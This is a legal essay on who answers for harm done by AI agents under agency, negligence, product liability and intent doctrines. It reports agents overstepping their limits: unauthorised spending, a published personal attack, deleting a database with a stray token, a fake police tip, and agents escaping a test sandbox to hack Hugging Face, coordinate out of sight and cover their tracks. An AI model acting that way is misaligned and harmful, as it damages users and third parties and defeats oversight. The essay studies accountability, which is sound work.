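Yao applies this to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not afford it and the organisers threatened to bar him, but he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classes the case as collaboration, because the sponsorship was a means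 of getting to Davos. The agent chose how to pursue Heyneman's goal, so he resembles the client of an independent contractor. The developer or deployer may be liable if the product had no spending cap or confirmation step. A user who knowingly let the agent make payments at its own discretion could share the blame.

In another case, from February 2026, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its proposed contribution was rejected. The operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and did not review the post. In Yao's analysis, the incident began as collaboration, moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and ended when the agent failed to ask before publishing it. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

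### Problems with the contractor comparison

Yao's comparison with contractors relies on the control the user exercised. Heyneman did not choose whom the agent contacted or what terms it offered, so he did not control the means. But agency law also counts the right to control, and a manager who tells an assistant "get me into Davos" and goes to bed is still the assistant's employer. The comparison is more convincing for products that don't let users set a spending limit or require approval, since those users have little right to control the means. For other products, the comparison risks rewarding users for not supervising. Yao reduces this risk by letting courts blame users who knowingly grant too much autonomy, but that makes users liable for their own fault rather than the agent's.

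The contractor rule is also easier to accept for human contractors because the victim can sue them. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, by analogy with a company that equips a contractor with dangerous tools. This may be good policy, but it does not follow from the contractor rule, and the victim would still have to prove that the design was defective or careless. Sometimes the operator also does much of the developer's job. The coding agent reportedly ran on a setup like OpenClaw, software that people host themselves, so the operator may well have been the one who failed to install a review step.

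The boundary between a bad method and a new goal is also blurry. The landlord's false post seems to be a bad method, because public shame might get the rent paid. The attack on the maintainer might have been a way of getting the code accepted, or it might have had nothing to do with the task. An agent's log may include its stated reasons, but these may not be what produced its behaviour. The defendant will also often hold the log. Yao recognises this conflict of interest and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective. Yao also admits that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual rulings. Another problem Yao acknowledges is that users may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them, and Anthropic's experience with approval prompts suggests that many will.

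### Whether operators should answer as employers do

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a start-up founder who uses a team of AI agents where most founders would hire a few people. After the founder's first instructions, the agents work without human oversight. If the founder would be liable for harm done by employees but not for harm done by AI agents, the law gives companies a reason to replace employees with agents, and the people the agents injure bear the loss. The founder also keeps the profits and decides how much of the business to hand over to the agents. This seems to me the best argument for treating operators like employers.

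The usual objection to holding operators liable is that they seldom control how a developer trained a model and do not know how it tends to behave. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people cannot perfectly monitor or control their AI agents, and that holding them liable may then seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective". *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* gives the example of an AI agent that screens job applicants and gradually starts to discriminate in a way that nobody at the company intended. It argues that the company may lack the control that vicarious liability requires, and calls the result an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which an organisation benefits from an AI's actions but escapes liability for the harm.

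This asks for more control than the law requires of employers. Employers do not control their employees' upbringing and cannot read their minds, and the right to control someone's work has never meant being able to predict everything that person does. Hiring is also a poor example of a gap in practice because, as the article notes, American anti-discrimination law already makes employers liable for the discriminatory effects of hiring software, even when a vendor built it.

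The objection is stronger when it concerns who can fix the problem. An employer can check references, and employees have reasons to behave when nobody is watching, including the fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. A landlord can test an AI agent on a few sample letters, but the developer may replace the model the following week. The same model may work for thousands of other landlords. If it tends to invent accusations, the developer can correct this for all of them, while each landlord can only restrict what the agent can do.

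A sensible compromise would be for the operator to compensate the victim and then recover the money from the developer when the fault lay in the model. The tenant knows who the landlord is but can't easily tell whether the accusation came from the model's training, the product's hidden instructions or the landlord's settings. The landlord is only slightly better placed to find out. The compromise would fail if the subscription contract excluded claims against the developer, so legislators would probably have to limit such exclusions.

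The case for employer-style liability is also weaker for private individuals than for businesses. A letting agency can insure itself and include the premium in its fees, but someone who uses an AI agent to book a holiday has no customers to share the cost. This objection is not decisive, because households are liable for the people they employ, but few people who subscribe to an app think of themselves as employers.

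*How to Count AIs* proposes that people deploy capable AI agents through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", whose owners would have limited liability. It argues that this limit would encourage people to use these companies, but leaves room for stronger employer liability if experience showed that owners should bear more of the cost. The tenant would then have a company to sue, but a company set up to run one AI agent could easily have less money than the claim is worth, unless the law required it to hold capital or insurance.

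## Care: when harm by an AI agent is its operator's or developer's own fault

Even if no court will treat the landlord as the AI agent's employer, the tenant can argue that the landlord was careless to let the agent post on a public message board unsupervised. That argument doesn't depend on whose act the post was. The tenant could make a similar claim against the company that built the agent.

The US government is relying heavily on claims like these. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will make AI safer than new rules would. But few precedents show who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or how careful a developer has to be.

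### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes this as a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the loss is purely financial.

Carelessness also matters in defamation, the tort that covers harm to reputation. In the United States, a private person who sues over a false accusation must usually show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether it was true. The defendant must also have communicated the accusation to someone other than the person accused, and a careless act can be enough for that. For example, someone who writes an insulting letter and leaves it open on a shared desk may be liable when a colleague reads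 it. The landlord did not write the accusation, but connecting the agent to the board without checking the agent's posts could be a similar careless act.

Whether the landlord breached the duty depends on what precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

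Suppose there was a 1 in 200 chance that the agent would post something false about the tenant, and that this would do $20,000 of damage. The expected loss was $100, and reading the post first would have taken the landlord a minute. On these invented figures, the landlord was clearly careless. For a letting agency that sends 300 messages a day, reading them all would be much more expensive, but it could still disconnect the message board at almost no cost. Courts seldom have real figures to put into the formula, so it is mainly useful for focusing attention on a specific precaution.

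Operators and developers can each take precautions that the other cannot. The landlord chose the task, the accounts and the amount of supervision, and could have stopped the agent at the first odd email. The developer chose how to train and test the model, what it does by default, and what to tell customers about its faults. Official guidance can help a court decide which precautions were reasonable. For example, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that American security agencies now urge organisations to keep logs, supervise their agents, and give them "least-privilege access", meaning only the permissions a task requires.

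The claimant must also show that the precaution would have prevented the harm. This can be difficult when the missing precaution is an approval prompt. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a plainly dangerous command, so a developer could argue that one more prompt would not have prevented the harm. That argument would not help the landlord much, because most people would notice that a message accuses their tenant of cheating.

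### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Negligence law does not require anyone to foresee the exact course of events. This weakens a defence that defendants will often raise, that they could not have foreseen what happened because AI agents do surprising things.

The standard illustration is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords. Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because burns were an obvious risk of leaving lamps where children might play with them, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

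In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia, a ship's crew carelessly let oil spill into Sydney Harbour. Some of it drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and caught fire. The judges accepted that the crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The shipowners' side was therefore not liable for the fire damage to the wharf, even though it was foreseeable that the oil would foul it.

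The landlord therefore did not have to foresee this particular accusation, only that the agent might post something false and damaging. Copyright requires much more, because an author must have determined the actual expression. So the landlord can be at fault for a post even though no American court would call the landlord its author. These results are consistent because negligence depends on whether the landlord should have guarded against a risk, while authorship depends on where the words came from.

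Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. A court could make any harm foreseeable by describing it as "AI agents sometimes do something bad", or make none foreseeable by requiring a description as specific as "the agent will accuse this tenant of cheating two earlier landlords". American courts often handle this by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Leaving the message board connected was careless because of what the agent might say there. If the post had instead triggered a bug that took the whole board offline, the landlord would have a good argument that this was a different kind of harm.

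### California's section 1714.46

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, stops defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, they can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of the blame that belongs to others).

Section 1714.46 probably removes the argument that a machine's independent choice breaks the causal link between a person's conduct and the harm. Courts sometimes release a careless defendant from liability when another person later does something extraordinary, such as deliberately setting fire to spilled petrol. Under section 1714.46, an AI agent's decision cannot release a defendant in this way.

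The statute does not make anybody liable by itself, so the tenant would still have to prove that the landlord was careless or that the product was defective. A developer could still show that its model had nothing to do with the harm, or that the operator had switched off the safeguards. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, which may sound much like the forbidden defence. A judge would have to distinguish "the agent decided to do it" from "no reasonable company would have guarded against it". The rule about kinds of harm helps, because an agent's unexpected decision often causes a foreseeable kind of damage.

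Comparative fault lets defendants shift blame to each other, but presumably not to the software. If the landlord is 60% at fault, the other 40% must be assigned to people or companies. This is sensible because the tenant would in effect bear any share assigned to the AI agent.

### Defective products

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so in principle the victim does not have to show that its maker was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if its design makes the whole line unreasonably dangerous. The third kind of defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings.

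The first kind fits AI agents badly, because every customer uses the same model, so a false accusation doesn't come from one defective copy. A claim about design is more promising. In many states, the victim has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The tenant might say that the agent should have been designed to ask before posting in public, or to run an automated check on the post. Anthropic's automated check stopped most of the dangerous commands in its study, which suggests that such designs can work, at least for code. But deciding whether an alternative was reasonable means weighing costs against risks, much as in negligence, so design claims are less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

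American courts also have to decide whether AI is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed. That was an early ruling in one case, and it does not settle whether an AI agent that a landlord rents by the month is a product. Product liability is also of little use against the landlord, who uses the agent but does not sell it.

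The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes a manufacturer liable for a defect in its product, however careful it was. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Such suppliers could include the developer of a model used in someone else's agent.

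The directive also helps victims with proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it when the victim shows that it is likely. But manufacturers still have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, though member states may restrict it.

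The directive would give the landlord's tenant little help, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not damage to reputation. The tenant could claim under it only if the accusation caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Companies cannot claim under the directive.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

For a few activities, such as blasting, a defendant is liable for harm even if the product was sound and everyone was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, bases a model bill on this rule. The Institute says such activities carry a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate, and that a small number of actors carry them out and profit from them. The bill, summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make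 the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Institute would also bar companies from ever arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

The argument is fairly strong for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it does not extend to ordinary agents. American courts usually also ask whether an activity is common, which is why driving does not count, though it kills many people. Using an AI agent to chase rent is now quite common, and reading its messages would remove most of the danger. If the rule applies anywhere, it applies to developing and releasing the most capable models, which very few companies do.

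The Institute also asserts that every catastrophe an AI model causes results from the decisions of those who designed, trained and released it. Those decisions are always among the causes, but a user's decisions may have mattered more.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An accident in April 2026 shows how many people can contribute to the harm an AI agent does. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described on X how a coding agent deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

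By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details did not match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses, but the token could also be used to delete data. The agent sent a single command, and the database was deleted in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the latest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

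When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not checked. A model's account of its own reasons is not very reliable, but the record of commands supports the important point, that the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the main facts. He said the agent had used a valid token and an older part of Railway's interface had deleted the data immediately, without the delay that applied when customers deleted things through its website. Railway recovered the data within days and added the delay to the older part of the interface.

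At least four parties could have prevented the loss:

- **PocketOS** could have kept the token where the agent could not read it, and a recent backup with another provider. Crane said that Railway had not warned him how much the token could do, which is a reasonable answer on the first point but not on the second.
- **Cursor** could have stopped the command or asked Crane to approve it. Crane complained that it had advertised protection against destructive commands. A tool cannot recognise every dangerous command in advance, but deleting a storage volume is one of the easier ones to recognise.
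- **Anthropic** could have trained the model more thoroughly not to use passwords it comes across, or to guess before doing something irreversible. This would have protected the most people, but it is also the least certain remedy, since no developer can yet guarantee how a model will behave.
- **Railway** could have offered tokens with narrower powers, delayed every deletion, and stored backups separately. These are old precautions against human mistakes, and they would have worked whatever the agent was thinking.

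On these facts, Railway's omissions look the most serious, because the precautions it failed to take were easy and reliable. PocketOS's lack of a backup comes next. The case against Anthropic is harder to assess without knowing how often the model did things like this in testing and what the company told its customers.

Foreseeability would not be much of an obstacle for any of the four. In July 2025, a coding agent from another company, Replit, had deleted an investor's production database during a test project, and this was widely known among programmers. Anyone who had heard about it could foresee that a coding agent might destroy data it could reach, even without predicting the stray token or the mismatched login.

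A lawsuit by PocketOS would still face problems that have nothing to do with AI. Its losses were mainly financial, and courts usually leave such losses between businesses to their contracts. Software contracts often cap what the supplier owes. The European directive would not help, because PocketOS is a company and the data was for business use. The rental firms would face similar problems and would probably sue PocketOS first, since it was the only one of the four they had dealt with.

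### Dividing the loss

If the case did go to trial, a court in most American states could divide the loss by comparative fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss was $100,000 and the court assigned 45% of the fault to Railway, 30% to PocketOS, 15% to Cursor and 10% to Anthropic. PocketOS would bear $30,000 and recover the rest. Two juries might well divide the fault differently, but a rough division still seems better than making one party pay for everything.

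Contracts can undo this division of responsibility. Future of Life Institute (2026), in the summary of a second model bill, objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the AI model. It says developers have exclusive control over the training data, testing and safety mechanisms that determine what a model does. PocketOS is a partial counterexample, since other companies controlled the token, the backups and the delay, but the complaint about contracts is still fair. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of relying on AI, including errors they could not have caught.

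One way to prevent this is to limit what the contracts can say. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would stop companies from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit their liability for harm by an AI system. The bill would also apply product liability to AI and, in some cases, let victims sue the deployer in place of the developer, which resembles the compromise that seemed sensible for employer-style liability. UIC Law Library notes that deployers would be liable in their own right if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

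### Risky agents without intentions

Everyone in the PocketOS case had failed to take an obvious precaution. Legal scholars disagree more about cases where such a failure is hard to find.

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that liability for harm by an AI program should not depend on whether the program intended it. If it did, people could escape liability by giving work to AI, which has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin suggest that the law could either treat an AI program as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard of conduct, such as reasonable care. In either case, using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

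That last principle is attractive. A landlord who sends a debt collector to a tenant has to take care in choosing and instructing the collector, and it would be odd if buying software instead removed that obligation. The principle also avoids a debate about machine minds that courts are unlikely to resolve.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is less confident that existing law can handle this. AI agents might do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law," he said in an interview quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article mentions that Anthropic's models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who did that would probably have committed an offence, but such offences usually require somebody to know that the tip is false.

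*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies a gap in civil law too. A victim normally has to prove negligence, which means naming a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer might do everything that experts recommend and still release something dangerous. Weil also objects that the law restricts punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. An AI catastrophe might do more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of having to pay compensation would deter too little. Weil wants courts to be able to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) again calls for the law to change so that AI companies are held responsible for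 what their systems do.

Weil disagrees with Ayres and Balkin less than it first appears, because they describe standards the law could adopt, while Weil describes what would happen under the standards it mostly has now. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would close the gap that comes from asking about intention, but not the gap that remains when every human was careful, unless that standard were strict liability.

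The size of that second gap depends on how often AI agents do serious harm without anybody having been careless. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a US Senate hearing, describes a recent incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face, and covered their tracks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it. But a negligence claim would not require intent. A court could ask whether the test environment was secure enough for agents with known hacking skills, and the escape is some evidence that it was not. The gap seems real but narrower than Weil's warning might suggest, at least until developers become so careful that accidents no longer reveal obvious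 mistakes.

Another advantage of strict liability is that it affects decisions that negligence law rarely examines. Under negligence law, a developer only has to take reasonable care, so it gains nothing in court from exceeding the accepted standard or from delaying a release because that standard is too low. A developer that has to pay for all the harm has a financial reason to do both. But it may also pay for harm that users could easily have prevented. Reducing damages when the victim was careless solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help when a careless operator harms a stranger.

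### Two bills in Congress

Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether reasonable care should be enough to avoid liability. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), it would make operators and developers liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law. 葉 reports that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute that Amazon used against Perplexity. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator's liability would require knowledge and recklessness about the damage. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases.

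The stricter standard for developers makes sense, because they can test what a model can do and most operators cannot. A landlord whose rent agent unexpectedly broke into the tenant's bank account would probably not be liable under this bill, but the developer might be. Criminal penalties for what a company merely should have known are more questionable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness for that.

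Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released her proposal on October 7. A press release carried by Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that the proposal would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

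The difference would be clearest in a case like the Hugging Face one. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the two sides would argue about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and much of the evidence would be inside OpenAI. Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face could win by showing that OpenAI's agents did the damage, without proving anything about the safeguards. Of the two proposals, only Trahan's therefore addresses Weil's complaint about provable negligence.

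Trahan's draft also seems to reach further, since the Hawley-Murphy bill covers only hacking. The landlord's false post is not hacking, so the Hawley-Murphy bill would not help the tenant, who might still have a claim against the developer under the CLAIM Act. PocketOS may fall outside both bills. Its agent used a valid token, so a court might not call the deletion unauthorised access, and PocketOS was a customer rather than a third party.

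Strict liability for developers would be less fair in the landlord's case than in Hugging Face's. In Hugging Face's case, OpenAI was running its own test, so there was no separate operator to share the blame. The landlord chose to connect a public account and read nothing. A rule that made the developer pay for all the harm would give other landlords little reason to be more careful. A better version would let the tenant collect from the developer and the developer recover a share from a careless landlord.

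Neither proposal seems to have become law by early December. Trahan's is still a discussion draft, which a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing a bill. The Hawley-Murphy bill has supporters in both parties, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

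## Intent: wrongs that depend on what someone meant or knew

A careless landlord may have to pay for a false accusation, but fraud requires more than carelessness. Suppose the AI agent had falsely told the tenant by email that a court had ordered an eviction and that only immediate payment would stop it. If the landlord had written this knowing it was untrue, it would probably be fraud. If a human letting agent had done so, the letting agent would have committed the fraud, and the landlord might have to pay for it as the employer. With the AI agent, no person knew that the tenant was being told something false. The landlord knew there was no court order but not that the email mentioned one. The developer may have known that its model sometimes invents things, but had never heard of the tenant.

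The right to control the agent doesn't fill this gap, because a landlord could have complete power to stop the email without meaning to deceive anyone. A finding of fraud can also lead to punitive damages or prison. The US crime of wire fraud requires "knowing or willing participation in a scheme to defraud", according to *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress (Berris, 2023). Hacking law is similar, because people routinely enter other people's computers with permission, and the crime lies largely in knowingly doing so without it.

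### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped from this environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that, according to the independent evaluator METR, more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

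No human told the agents to do this, but they left a written record of their reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but weighed this against the goal of solving the task. A second had qualms and paused, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

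A team at OpenAI had some warning in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company connected its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

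### Whose intent hacking law could use

Paul Ohm told the Senate that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A company has no mind, so courts convict companies by attributing to them what their employees knew and meant. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face on the job, courts would probably have attributed their intent to OpenAI. But AI agents are software, not employees, so there is no employee's intent to attribute.

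The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. They can use technical barriers, explicit warnings, or the defendant's own statements as evidence. The agents' notes would be excellent evidence against the agents, but the Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case that only a person can "access" a computer under this statute. The defendant would therefore have to be OpenAI or somebody who worked there.

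Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to this statute in its present form. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, was more optimistic, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that a repeat would be at least "knowing". Repeated incidents make it harder to claim ignorance, but Kajunju seems to move too quickly from knowing about a risk to knowing about a break-in. A large haulage company does not knowingly injure a person just because it knows that its drivers will injure somebody this year.

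Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think this could be enough. One clause of the statute covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that giving a very capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to evidence for this in a May 2026 paper on the same test, written partly by people who worked at OpenAI. An earlier model had succeeded 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it used a weakness other than the assigned one.

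However, recklessness in this clause applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The access was intentional in both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and disabled computers across the country. The Second Circuit held that the government did not have to prove he meant to cause the damage, but he did mean his program to enter other people's computers. In the other case, a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and accidentally damaged the car. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

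A civil suit raises the same problem under state law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused someone or something else to do so. Causing access better describes what OpenAI did, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI did so knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The events of late May give this claim some support, although seeing agents reach the internet doesn't mean knowing that they will break into another company. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

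LASST also relies on California's section 1714.46, but that rule only removes a defence, and LASST still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI could accept responsibility for what its agents did and still say it did not know they were doing it.

### The person who set the system up

If no person had the relevant knowledge or intent when the act occurred, a court can look at what someone knew or intended earlier. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut off the market's price data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

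Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But computers had made the trades on both sides, and no human at B2C2 knew about them at the time, so the court looked at the knowledge of the programmer who had written B2C2's software. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when the program lacked market data. The court asked whether he had known, when he wrote the program or at any time up to the trades, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake. The majority held that he had not, so the contracts stood.

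Looking at the programmer's state of mind works well for a program like B2C2's, which did exactly what its code specified. When the programmer thought about the fallback price, he was thinking about what later happened. But nobody wrote "tell the tenant there is a court order" into the landlord's agent. A court that looked only for someone who had considered that particular lie would almost never find one, and operators would escape responsibility most easily when their agents were least predictable. It is also unclear whether the "programmer" of an AI agent is the developer who trained the model or the landlord who gave it a goal.

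Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, but only if the original intent was criminal. Someone who tries to kill one person and kills another instead is still guilty of murder. But a person who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by has no criminal intent to transfer, though they may have been very careless. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff intended hacking because they set the agents hacking tasks, but the staff are more like the person on the range, because they meant the agents to attack test software that they were free to attack.

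Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. His approach suits AI agents better in one respect, because an operator who finds out about a lie and keeps the money can no longer claim innocence. It helps little when the harm is done before anyone finds out. *Quoine* was also a contract case, and a court should want stronger evidence of knowledge before it sends someone to prison.

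### Innocent instruments

An adult who tells a six-year-old to take a stranger's purse, intending to keep it, is guilty of theft. The law treats the child as an innocent instrument and combines the child's act with the adult's intent. Under a general rule, US federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly. If the person directing an AI agent has a guilty mind, the agent's lack of one is therefore no obstacle to holding that person liable.

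If someone tells an AI agent to break into a former partner's email, the law can easily hold that person responsible. Johnson notes that people who use software to hack can face charges, and Cohen and colleagues mention a June 2026 executive order that makes such prosecutions a priority. The same rule can also apply to an outsider who plants an instruction in a document that causes a landlord's agent to steal from a tenant. Only the outsider intended the theft, so the outsider is the thief, even though the agent runs on the landlord's subscription.

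A person can intend a wrong without planning every detail. If the landlord had told the agent to frighten the tenant with whatever lies would work, the landlord would have intended deception, even without knowing that the agent would invent a court order. But somebody must have meant a wrong of roughly the kind that occurred. The known facts of the Hugging Face case don't meet this requirement, and an instruction to "get the late rent paid" is a poor basis for a fraud charge.

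### Inferring intent from what the system did

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, suggests that courts worry too much about finding an actual thought. It argues that the law uses intent as a tool for assigning responsibility and has never needed to know what anyone was really thinking. For example, in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had looked serious. Criminal courts also infer intent from conduct, and they attribute intent to corporations.

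Gervais and Nay separate three matters that people often confuse. Status is whether an AI system is a legal person with rights, and they oppose making it one. Attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what the system does. Governance covers managing risk and paying for harm, through means such as regulation and insurance. A court could therefore treat the Hugging Face agents' conduct as intentional and attribute it to OpenAI without giving the agents legal status. Gervais and Nay deny that this amounts to AI personhood, because the system gains no rights and a human or company is still responsible.

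This argument is convincing about personhood but less convincing about fairness to the person held responsible, who may be blamed for an intent that no human had. The comparison with corporations only partly answers this concern, because courts usually attribute intent to a company based on what people in it knew or meant.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) recommends using them to organise a case but points out that they are not yet a recognised legal test.

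Autonomy and initiative measure how far the system's actions departed from what a human asked for. A large departure suggests that the system chose the harmful step itself. Gervais and Nay had pairs of AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, and the agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. An operator could object that the further an agent strays from its instructions, the less reason there is to think that the operator meant what it did, even if there is more reason to call the agent's conduct purposeful.

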